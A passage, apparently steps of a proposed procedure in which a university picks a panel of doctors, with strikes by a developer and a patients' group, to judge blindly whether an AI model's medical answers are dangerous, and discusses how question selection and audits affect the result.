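6. The university draws nine of the remaining doctors. Say six of the 30 work mainly with elderly patients and judge dosing errors severely. Without strikes, at least one of them would get a seat 91% of the time. If the developer strikes four of the six and the patients' group strikes four other doctors, the figure falls to 66%.

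7. The doctors rate the model's answers separately, without knowing which company made it, and the majority decides whether each answer is dangerous. Whoever chose the questions put to the model may have had more influence over the result than all eight strikes. Each party could supply half of the questions, though the critic would then pick the hardest it could find and the developer the easiest, and the 2% figure would no longer describe ordinary use. A random sample of real users' questions would be better, but the developer holds those records.

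8. The university publishes the verdict and the number of strikes each side used, and keeps the names for an audit. Eight strikes are too few to reveal discrimination, so the audit will be of little use until the same developer has been through the procedure several times.
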